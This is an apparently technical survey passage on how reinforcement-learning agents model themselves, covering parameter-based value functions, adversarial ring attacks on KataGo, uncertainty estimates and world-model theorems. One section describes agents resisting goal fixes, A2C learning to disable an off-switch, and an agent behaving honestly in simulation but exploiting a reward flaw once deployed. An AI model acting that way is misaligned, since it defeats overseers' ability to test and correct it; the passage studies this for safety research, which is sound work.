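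Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its environment, which is to use a single predictor for its actions and percepts, so that the same rules have to explain both. They ask whether this agent, which they call joint AIXI, can still learn how its environment works. They do not analyse overwriting.

The predictor averages over a large class of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that have predicted the history well. Since the history now includes the agent's actions, a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the actions well, even if it predicts the percepts badly. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent the agent from learning even a trivial environment, in which each percept simply repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability the predictor gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1. Ordinary AIXI's predictor doesn't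 have this problem.

A rescaled version of the joint predictor, in which the probabilities always add up to one, does learn any deterministic environment. It is an open problem whether it also learns random ones. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose those actions itself. Still, the result shows that predicting itself and its environment together may make an agent worse at predicting the environment.

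Other proposals deal with overwriting more directly. Wyeth and Hutter describe a model by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the environment, so the environment can change the agent like anything else. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence, and they prefer reflective AIXI, which can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. But because reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, they consider it unclear how it would treat its own improvement.

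### Value functions that take the weights as an input

To value a change realistically, an agent needs to predict the weights it will have afterwards and estimate how well an agent with those weights would perform. Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) developed a method for the second step in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*. An ordinary value function evaluates one policy, and as it is updated to follow an improving agent, it loses information about earlier policies. A parameter-based value function also takes the policy's weights, θ, as an input, so it can evaluate many policies. Faccio and colleagues define three forms: V(θ) for a whole episode, V(s, θ) for a given state, and Q(s, a, θ) for a given action in a state.

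To learn V(θ), the agent adds random noise to its weights, plays an episode, and stores the noisy weights with the total reward. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the weights. The agent then changes its weights in the direction the critic predicts will increase the reward, and repeats the process. The critic can estimate the effect of a change to the agent's parameters before the agent makes it, which MuZero's value head can't do.

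Faccio and colleagues first tried this on a simple control problem with a linear policy. Early in training, V(θ) was accurate only near the policies the agent had tried, but after 1,000 episodes it was more accurate across the range of possible weights. They then tested all three forms on standard control tasks, using linear policies and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. V(θ) did at least as well as Augmented Random Search, a strong method that also searches over weights, in every task. The other two forms did very well at Swimmer and at driving a car up a hill, but were slow to learn to balance a pendulum when the policy was a deep network. All three failed at Reacher, which a standard method that explores by varying actions learned quickly. Faccio and colleagues conjecture that the space of weights is hard to search in this task. They also report that the learned value functions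 could produce new policies that outperformed every policy seen in training.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the approach becomes harder to use as they grow. A policy with eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has 4,866 weights, and the critic takes all of them as inputs. Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the policy unchanged but changes the critic's input, so the critic has to learn that the two are equivalent.

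Policy fingerprinting describes a network by its behaviour. It runs the policy on a small set of test inputs and gives the outputs to the value function. The description stays the same size however many weights the policy has, and policies that behave alike get similar descriptions. But if a corrupted weight affects the policy's behaviour only in situations unlike the test inputs, the fingerprint would not change.

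Neither method predicts the change itself. If the assembly robot had V(s, θ) and knew which weights the faulty port would install, it could estimate that its value afterwards would be 2, but it would need another model to predict those weights. It could predict its own learning more easily by running its learning procedure on imagined data, though the result would depend on how realistic the data were. Even with the right weights, the value estimate may be poor, because the noise in training produces weights close to those of policies the agent has used, and a memory fault could produce very different ones.

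### Is it safer to leave the parameters out?

An agent that doesn't model its parameters has no reason to protect them when it plans, which could make it easier to correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent, which does model changes to itself, would resist designers who tried to fix a badly specified goal, since it would judge the fix by its current goal. It might also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. An agent that doesn't model these changes has neither incentive. Langlois and Everitt argue that designers can use this by choosing algorithms that ignore certain properties of their environment and so are easier to control.

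Langlois and Everitt illustrate the point with a supervisor who tests an agent in simulation before letting it act for real. The agent can exploit a flaw in the reward in both settings, but if it does so in simulation, the supervisor stops the real run. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor always caught them. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably preferable, because they made the flaw obvious.

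The argument against leaving these changes out of the model is that an agent that can't foresee damage to itself may cause it. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, the two algorithms that left the off switch alone were also the two that drank the whisky. An agent with corrupted weights may be dangerous to others, and people who rely on it can no longer expect it to behave as it did in testing.

The designer can get the desired behaviour in both tasks, but only by deciding in advance which changes the agent should take into account. The designer can treat whisky as part of the environment's dynamics by recording intended moves, and treat a supervisor's interruption as an override by recording executed ones. Langlois and Everitt note that this requires the change to depend only on the policy's action probabilities in the current state. A supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy, as in the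 simulation example, doesn't meet this condition.

A planner trained like MuZero would also be less indifferent to correction than "ignorant" suggests. In the off-switch task, an interrupted agent stays where it is and loses 1 at every step, so its recorded rewards after an interruption are low. In Leike and colleagues' experiments, A2C learned to press the button that disabled the off-switch without needing a model of its own parameters. Like MuZero, A2C learns from the rewards it actually receives over several steps. MuZero could learn to avoid being switched off through the same process that would teach it to avoid whisky.

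The agent learns what to avoid from its past experience. If engineers regularly edit the assembly robot's weights and its rewards fall each time, it can learn to avoid the engineers just as it learns to avoid the faulty port. Before the first edit or the first faulty port, it has no recorded rewards to learn from, so it has no reason to resist an engineer's first correction or to stay away from a port that will wreck it.

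## Can the model represent the agent's own weaknesses?

A *weakness* is a situation in which the agent's own policy, value estimate or model is wrong. For example, the assembly robot misjudges shiny parts and drops them. A faulty port is not a weakness in this sense, because the fault is outside the robot.

When the weakness is in the policy, the value estimate can still be right, because the value head can learn that the robot gets little reward from shiny parts. An error in the value estimate itself is harder to represent, because a network that contained the exact correction could apply it and remove the error. At most, an agent could represent roughly where its remaining value errors are likely and how large they might be.

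### Errors that produce no loss

In Atari, MuZero's value targets are computed partly by the networks they train, which can hide an error. Suppose the robot is working carefully, which as before earns 1 per step and is worth 10. A crate of shiny parts is ten steps away in the queue. When the robot reaches it, it will drop parts and earn nothing for three steps, then return to earning 1 per step. The true value is 10 − 0.9¹⁰·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 9.06.

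The value network was not trained on shiny parts, so it gives every state a value of 10. A five-step target adds five rewards of 1, worth 4.10 after discounting, to the network's estimate for the state five steps later, worth 0.9⁵·10 = 5.90. The target is therefore 10, which matches the network's estimate for the current state, so the loss is zero even though both the target and the estimate are wrong.

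The loss appears only when a recorded window reaches the crate. The target at the first dropped part is 7.29, and training lowers the estimate toward it. Further training carries the correction back to earlier states if the robot can observe something, such as a label on the crate, that distinguishes this queue from an ordinary one. Without such a sign, the network can only lower its estimate slightly for all queues.

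In board games, the value target is the game's final result rather than a network's estimate. But the program plays these games against itself, so its opponent has the same weaknesses.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained through self-play. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling its last *liberty*, an empty point next to the group. Like AlphaZero, KataGo searches with the true rules, so its search tree contains only boards that could arise in a game. If it misjudges a position, the error comes from its policy and value heads. MuZero searches with a learned model, which can add further errors.

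Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the *adversary*, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights, played against frozen copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. During its search it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. As the adversary improved, the researchers matched it against stronger versions of KataGo, and then let KataGo search more.

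The first adversary in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It created positions where KataGo passed too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After a hard-coded rule against early passing was added to KataGo, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

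They then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million simulations per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

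Human amateurs can beat this adversary, so it wins by exploiting a specific fault in its opponent, not by playing Go well. A Go expert on the team learned the method from its game records and used it by hand to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

For most of a typical game it lost to the adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary's value network was less confident and changed its estimates much more slowly. It had in effect learned a fact about KataGo, because the positions the adversary aims for are good only against a player who mishandles them. So the weakness was learnable, but KataGo's own training data contained too little evidence of it.

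Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. A few channels in the network's 26th layer differed sharply between them, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. So KataGo's activations depended on whether the ring was closed, even though its estimate of who would win was wrong. An engineer who found these channels would have found a representation of something on the board, not of KataGo's error about it.

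### Why self-play missed the fault

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in the discussion of the forum post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. An easy way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the group. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round and count the same liberties twice. Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring, even when he left the other tactical features unchanged. He guessed that large rings of vulnerable stones occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would do little to teach the network a more complicated method. He was over 70% confident in this general account.

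The part about convolutions has not held up well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A fine-tuned version of the ring adversary beat it in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause, because playing only an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. If both players overrate a ring, neither has a reason to attack it, so the game's result will rarely contradict their estimates.

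They found a second fault, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. It could normally recapture, but here superko, a rule against repeating an earlier board position, forbids the move. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu describes the fault as a blind spot of both the policy head and the value head, only two or three moves deep. The same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless because superko makes no difference. The network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. KataGo has an input that marks the moves superko forbids, but that input mattered so rarely that the network apparently never learned to use it here.

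### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's training run began using positions where the ring attack was already under way as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, the original ring adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

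Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried a more thorough defence, in which they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in over 95% of games at 256 simulations per move, but new adversaries kept finding rings that it misjudged. To a human, the differences between these rings are subtle and don't make them much harder to defend against.

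| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no ring positions in training | 4,096 | 97% |
| Same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
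| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from FAR.AI's version of *Beyond the Board*. The table shows that more search helps but isn't enough, even at 65,536 simulations, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. It doesn't show a trend over time, because the adversaries differ in how they were trained and for how long. The nine rounds also made KataGo harder to attack in some respects. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096.

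Newer networks may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers defends better against the ring adversary than a purely convolutional one. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. Neither source tests a new network against an adversary trained against that network, and every earlier defence failed that test.

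In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo without relying on the ring. He won two games out of three with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The handicap gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and he won it by calmly securing territory, so the result is little evidence of a blind spot. Shin did describe a different weakness, saying that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This would make sense for a program trained against itself, since a gamble works only if the opponent is likely to make a mistake that the program itself would not.

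### Comparing two estimates of the same value

Researchers have also tried to have an agent estimate its own errors without an opponent. An agent with a learned model can calculate the value of a state in several ways. It can ask the value head directly, or it can run the model forward k steps, add up the predicted rewards, and use the value head only for what comes after:

v_k(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏ·v(s_k)

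If the model and the value head were both exactly right, the estimates would agree on average for every k. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) therefore treats the spread between them as a measure of how little the agent has learned about a state. This needs no extra networks. The experiments included Muesli, an agent that learns a model like MuZero's but looks only one step ahead to make its policy targets. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of game levels, then measured the spread on those levels and on unseen ones. A single simulated sequence of actions gave nearly the same results as an average over 100. The paper reports that the spread is useful for exploration and for acting safely in unfamiliar conditions.

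Suppose the robot's shiny crate has just arrived. The model has learned that the next three steps will bring no reward, but the value head still outputs 10. The estimates for k = 0 to 3 are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the spread is a warning sign. If the model hasn't learned about the dropped parts either, all four estimates are 10 and the spread is zero, though the true value is 7.29.

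The method works when the model and the value head make different errors, as networks often do in unfamiliar situations. It misses errors they share, and they may share many because they are trained on the same recordings. KataGo is a discouraging example. Its search combines value estimates from many depths, using the true rules where MuZero would use a learned model, yet after thousands of simulations it still estimated a win probability above 99% in games it was about to lose. The estimates at different depths must have largely agreed, so their spread would probably have given little warning until late in the game.

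### Training the estimates to agree

*Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) uses the same disagreement as a training signal. Ordinary MuZero or Muesli training checks the model only along actions the agent took. Self-consistency training adds a loss that pushes the model and the value function to agree on imagined actions, which requires no new data from the environment. The paper finds that some versions of this loss improve both value estimates and the agent's behaviour.

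But agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The no-damage model from earlier is self-consistent, since its value for always rushing satisfies 20 = 2 + 0.9·20. Finding out that the true value is 2 would require a recording of a damaged arm.

Self-consistency training could even remove a useful warning. When the model predicts the dropped parts and the value head doesn't, training can make them agree either by teaching the value head about the drops or by making the model stop predicting them. The spread falls to zero in both cases. The outcome depends on how the designer sets up the loss and on whether the data still contain enough dropped parts to keep the model predicting them.

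### Search that keeps track of uncertainty

Ordinary tree search treats a well-supported estimate and a guess alike. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, developed a version that carries the uncertainty of its estimates through the tree. The idea is that a plan is only as reliable as the predictions along it. If the errors in those predictions are independent, their variances add up, with each step's variance discounted by γ²:

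variance of the plan's value = u₁ + γ²u₂ + … + γ²ᵏ⁻²u_k + γ²ᵏ·u_v

Here u₁ to u_k are the variances of the predicted rewards, and u_v is the variance of the value estimate at the end. Suppose the robot is almost certain about the next three rewards, with a variance of 0.04 each, but its value estimate has a variance of 1. The total variance is then about 0.63, or a standard deviation of 0.8, and most of it comes from the value estimate.

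The search can favour uncertain plans to learn from them. Oren and colleagues tested this on variations of Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration in which the reward is hard to find by chance. Standard AlphaZero and MuZero were practically unable to solve these tasks. The new search solved them much faster than an otherwise equivalent method that didn't use the search to estimate uncertainty.

An agent that seeks out uncertain situations will sometimes run into its own errors and record the losses, which solves part of the problem of representing its weaknesses. Under the usual search, the policy prior tends to keep the agent where its model is accurate, so it rarely collects such evidence. A designer could also penalize uncertainty, so that a robot that is uncertain about shiny crates avoids them until someone has tested it on them.

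But the search can only pass on the uncertainty it is given. Many uncertainty estimates measure how unfamiliar a state is, and an agent can be wrong in familiar states too. The shape in which KataGo gives away two stones is common in its training games, so an estimate based on familiarity would probably be low there. An estimate based on disagreement between the two heads would probably be low too, since both make the same mistake. Independence is also a strong assumption, because one misperception can affect every prediction along a plan. The errors then add up in the same direction, and the formula understates the total.

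### What would put a weakness into the model

A network can learn about a weakness only if the weakness causes losses during training often enough to be worth the network's capacity. Some observable sign must also come beforehand, or the network can't tell which situations are dangerous. KataGo's original training seems to have failed mainly because these losses were too rare. Wu reported that after two months in which a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started with rings on the board, KataGo's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. The superko fault shows that a sign doesn't help if it matters too rarely.

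Meeting these conditions can remove a weakness, leaving nothing for the model to represent. When KataGo learns to judge a type of ring correctly, for example, it handles that ring better. A weakness that training can't fix is more likely to remain for the network to predict. If the robot's camera can't resolve shiny surfaces, the robot will keep dropping shiny parts, its value for such a crate will settle at 7.29, and a planner will prefer other crates. Even then, the network may represent the low value as a property of the crate, not of the camera.

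Training against opponents that search for faults provides frequent losses, but only for the faults those opponents find. Wu points out that ring positions vary enormously, and that an adversary has little reason to look for another winning one once it has found one. The search also takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defence.

Other methods train an agent against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) compares two of these, League training and PSRO (policy-space response oracles), with a policy trained without an opponent. The researchers froze each policy and trained a new opponent to exploit it. Policies from the two-player methods were generally harder to exploit, but the new opponent eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

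Self-play does better in some games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trained by a form of self-play designed for games with hidden information. In a small three-player version, opponents trained to exploit Solly earned an average reward of about 1 per round against an early version, and less and less against later ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is. KataGo's weakness to ring attacks, for example, was unknown before 2022.

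Knowledge about a weakness can also go out of date as the agent learns. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary's early attacks on an old version of KataGo didn't transfer well to newer versions, and that the attack that beat the newest version didn't transfer well to the old one. If an engineer tested the assembly robot with awkward parts in March and gave its planner a list of the ones it dropped, by June the list could include parts the robot now handles well and omit others it has started to drop.

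## What level of competence would force a model to include the agent?

KataGo and the assembly robot each serve one purpose, and training corrects only the errors that affect that purpose. An agent that must achieve many different goals can get fewer facts wrong, because a fact that doesn't matter for one goal may matter for another. Several recent theorems build on this idea, showing that if an agent does well enough on enough goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. The agent's body is part of its environment, so the theorems may also show when an agent must contain information about itself.

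### Why one reward is not enough

Suppose that rushing breaks a sound arm with probability q instead of every time, and that the damage is permanent. Careful work still gives a reward of 1, rushing gives 2, and a damaged arm earns nothing. The value v of always rushing satisfies v = 2 + 0.9(1 − q)v, so v = 2/(0.1 + 0.9q). Always working carefully has a value of 10, so it is better than always rushing when q is above 1/9. If a robot that has learned the best policy for this reward works carefully, we can infer only that q is at least 1/9.

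Now suppose the owner varies R, the reward for rushing. Rushing is better if R is above 1 + 9q. If the robot chooses correctly for every R, the reward at which it starts to rush gives q exactly. If it rushes when R is 4 but not when R is 3, q must be between 2/9 and 1/3.

Each new reward narrows the range of possible values of q, much as each added policy or function shrinks the class of value-equivalent models. But unlike value equivalence, this requirement applies to the robot's choices, so it holds even if the robot has no separate model.

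### Reading probabilities off choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their environment has states, actions and transition probabilities, but no fixed reward. The agent receives a *goal*, which is to reach certain states or take certain actions either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either fix a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

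The agent is a policy that takes the history and the goal as inputs. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 80% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

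√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This holds however the agent was trained and whatever its architecture.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that the robot can repair its arm, and that rushing breaks a sound arm 30% of the time. An engineer who wants to find this number from the robot's policy gives it two ways to succeed:

- begin with careful work, then rush 50 times with a sound arm and break it at most k times;
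- begin with a repair, then rush 50 times with a sound arm and break it more than k times.

The robot repairs the arm after each break, so it can always complete the 50 rushes, but it can't influence how many of them break the arm. Its only decision is which outcome to bet on, and its first action shows which one it chose. The chance of at most 14 breaks is 45%, and the chance of at most 15 is 57%. As the engineer raises k from zero, an optimal robot switches to "at most k" when k reaches 15. Dividing 15 by 50 gives the break rate, 0.3. The engineer only needs to see the first action, so the robot doesn't have to break any arms.

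The method also works for a mediocre robot. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely outcome as long as that outcome is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch when k is 14, 15 or 16, which gives an estimate between 0.28 and 0.32.

The error bound reflects chance variation in the break rate, which is about √(P(1 − P)/N) over N rushes. Each rush takes two sub-goals, one for rushing with a sound arm and one for the outcome, and the first action takes another, so the depth is 2N + 1. Writing N in terms of the depth gives the formula above, apart from the factor 1 − δ, which allows for the agent's mistakes.

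| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Error is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.236 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. The bound is also loose. For the mediocre robot, it allows an error of 0.092, but the estimate is never off by more than 0.02.

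Goals that end after one step have no such effect, because Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal one-step agent places no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead to the desired states. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability. If the assembly robot's goal were to have an undamaged arm at the next step, it would work carefully whether rushing broke the arm 5% or 95% of the time.

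### Testing the method

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience and used a simplified procedure to recover the transition probabilities from each agent's choices. The average error fell from 0.171 with the least experience and goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with the most experience and the deepest goals. Deeper goals helped little when agents had only 500 steps of experience, reducing the error from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600.

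Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 4%. The theorem's worst-case condition may therefore be stricter than necessary. However, all of these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one.

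Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that do, as long as δ is below one half. An agent that flips a coin between two options already has at least half the best possible chance of success, so we could learn nothing about its world model from a weaker requirement.

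Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The engineer could offer the robot a choice between breaking the arm on the next rush and keeping it sound for the next several rushes. The chance of an immediate break is 0.3, while the chance of surviving three rushes is 0.343 and of surviving four is 0.240. An optimal robot would therefore bet on surviving three rushes but not four. From these two choices alone, the engineer could infer that the break rate is between 0.276 and 0.318.

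### Goals that mention the robot's own arm

Richens and colleagues don't discuss facts about the agent itself, so applying their theorem to the robot's arm is an inference. The theorem doesn't distinguish parts of the state that describe the agent from parts that describe its surroundings. If the robot observes its arm's condition and the other assumptions hold, a robot that is competent at goals about its arm must contain information about what damages the arm.

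Suppose the robot has a failure rate of 0.1, and we want a guarantee that its choices reveal the 30% break rate to within ten percentage points. By the formula, the robot then needs to be competent at goals of depth 49, which involve 24 rushes.

This requirement is stricter than value equivalence, which lets a model omit the charge of the backup battery. A robot that has to achieve goals such as "drain the battery and recharge it twice" can't ignore the charge. To be competent at every goal the theorem allows, the robot would have to contain information about every observed part of its body, however useless.

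In practice, few owners would train a robot on a goal such as breaking its arm more than 15 times in 50 attempts. If all its goals concern finished parts, the robot needs information about its arm only to the extent that damage affects its chances of finishing them. The proof needs only n goals for each transition, but those goals must mention the transition. The theorem therefore depends on the designer's choice of goals, just as value equivalence depends on the designer's choice of policies and functions.

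### Where the assumptions fail for the agent

The theorem assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which permanent damage makes impossible. Without repairs, the robot can break its arm only once, so it can't complete the 50 rushes. Cifuentes's simpler choice still makes sense, because neither breaking the arm on the next rush nor surviving four rushes requires a repair. If a robot made such choices correctly, we could still estimate the break rate from them.

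Permanent damage mostly affects how the robot could become competent, since it can't learn a break rate from a single break. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have to solve either-or tasks without repeated attempts, "perhaps due to risk of death", and that it would then need a world model. The theorem doesn't cover where that model would come from. The robot could learn from records of other robots or from a simulator. The factory could also fit a new arm every night, which would make the sound state reachable again and restore the assumption.

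The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities never change. Suppose that the chance of breaking the arm rises from 10% to 30% as the arm wears out. Then there is no single probability to infer from the robot's choices. Adding wear to the state makes the probability constant at each level of wear. But wear only increases unless someone replaces the arm, so the robot can't return to earlier states, and the reachability assumption fails.

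The agent's learning raises the same problem whenever the world responds to the agent's weights, as when an engineer sets the arm's speed limit after inspecting the robot's program. Adding the weights to the state would make the probabilities constant again. However, even a small policy network with 4,866 weights of 32 bits each has 2^155,712 possible settings, and the robot is unlikely to return to an earlier one.

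Including the weights also changes what competence means. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, which the robot can't follow once the faulty port has overwritten its weights. The robot would therefore fail many goals that involve plugging in, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the port.

Richens and colleagues also assume the agent observes the whole state, but robots don't normally observe their own weights. Cifuentes proved that the result still holds when the agent can't see everything, provided the goals refer to the true hidden states. For example, the engineer could set a goal that depends on how often the port corrupts the weights, and check whether the robot met it by reading the weights directly. A robot that chose well between such goals would have to contain information about the corruption rate, even though it could never tell whether it had succeeded.

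The result no longer holds if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. In Cifuentes's extreme case, every state looks the same, so an optimal agent doesn't need to know any transition probabilities. A robot whose goals all concern what its camera shows would need to contain information about its weights only where they affect the picture. Cifuentes also warns that his theorem might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because his proof relies on an agent that can wander at random for any length of time. Planners that discount future rewards, as MuZero does in Atari, are under that kind of time pressure.

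Finally, an agent can neglect rare events. In the 50-rush test, an optimal robot makes the same choices at any break rate below about 1.4%, including zero, because the most likely result is no breaks by a wide enough margin. Under the general bound, measuring a 1% rate to within a tenth of its value would take goals of depth 22,000 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1. A very competent agent's world model could therefore omit a memory fault that happens once in a million steps, even if the fault would destroy the agent.

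### Competence in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that only an optimal agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed level on all goals. Their proof has the agent repeat a task it does imperfectly. Suppose the robot succeeds at one task 95% as often as the best policy. If the goal is to do the task 14 times in a row, returning to the starting point each time, the robot succeeds only 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, as often as the best policy. With enough repetitions, this ratio gets as close to zero as we like. The proof covers agents whose actions depend only on the current state and goal, and it assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it would handle the task alone.

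This weakens one consequence of the earlier theorem. According to Richens and colleagues, even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned a very accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals. But if the failure rate rises with the length of the goals, this result may never apply to an imperfect agent.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They give the agent goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, such as breaking the arm exactly 14 times in 50 rushes or exactly 15 times. They then check whether the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability. If they are, the transition is *certified*, and the error of the estimate is at most

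1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ/(1 − 2δ) · P(1 − P)

for N trials and a failure rate δ below one half. For the 30% break rate and 50 rushes, a failure rate of 0.01 gives an error of at most 0.012, compared with 0.065 under the earlier bound. With a failure rate of 0.2, the new bound is worse, at 0.086 compared with 0.072, because its last term doesn't shrink as the number of trials grows.

Certification requires someone to already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so it can be used to audit the agent but not to discover how the world works. For example, an engineer who had measured the real break rate on a test bench could check whether the robot's choices reflected it.

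Without such a check, behaviour alone can be misleading. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour would count as competent. If the robot keeps rushing and failing at tasks that need a sound arm, an observer could conclude either that it is planning well with a model in which rushing is harmless, or that its model is right and its planning is poor. For this reason, Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions.

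The researchers tested the method in a maze with 625 squares. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent usually found a near-optimal route to both. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. These agents also planned with explicit models, which the researchers had built from limited random experience, so the test shows that certification can locate the accurate parts of an existing model.

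Lu and colleagues relate this to the "big world" hypothesis, which holds that the world contains far more possible goals than any limited agent could explore. An agent with limited experience and capacity should then be accurate mainly about the transitions its success depends on. This suggests that the robot would have accurate information about how rushing damages the arm, because many long tasks depend on it, but little information about the backup battery.

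An audit of this kind would also show the engineer where the robot's choices are consistent with reality and where they aren't. But the robot itself wouldn't need to contain this information, because the theorems only require an agent to contain information about the transitions it handles well.

### Adapting to a changed body

An agent can also be competent at coping with changes in its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that have to make good decisions after many different changes, such as someone setting a variable to a fixed value. They proved that, in almost all the tasks they consider, an optimal agent's decisions determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that affects the agent's success. The decisions of a slightly suboptimal agent determine an approximate causal model that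 may omit weak causal links.

Suppose the robot has to accept or refuse a fragile part without being able to check its arm first. Accepting earns 1 if the arm is sound and loses 3 if it is damaged, and refusing earns nothing, so the robot should accept if the chance of damage is below 25%. The engineer announces that she will deliberately damage a share of the arms, and raises that share until the robot starts to refuse. If it switches when the share reaches 20%, she can infer that the chance of damage without her intervention must be 6.25%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25.

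The result has two restrictions that matter for facts about the agent. It covers only tasks where the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it applies to damage someone else causes but not to damage the robot causes by rushing. Richens and Everitt also exclude changes to the agent's decision, so the result doesn't cover the corrupted weights.

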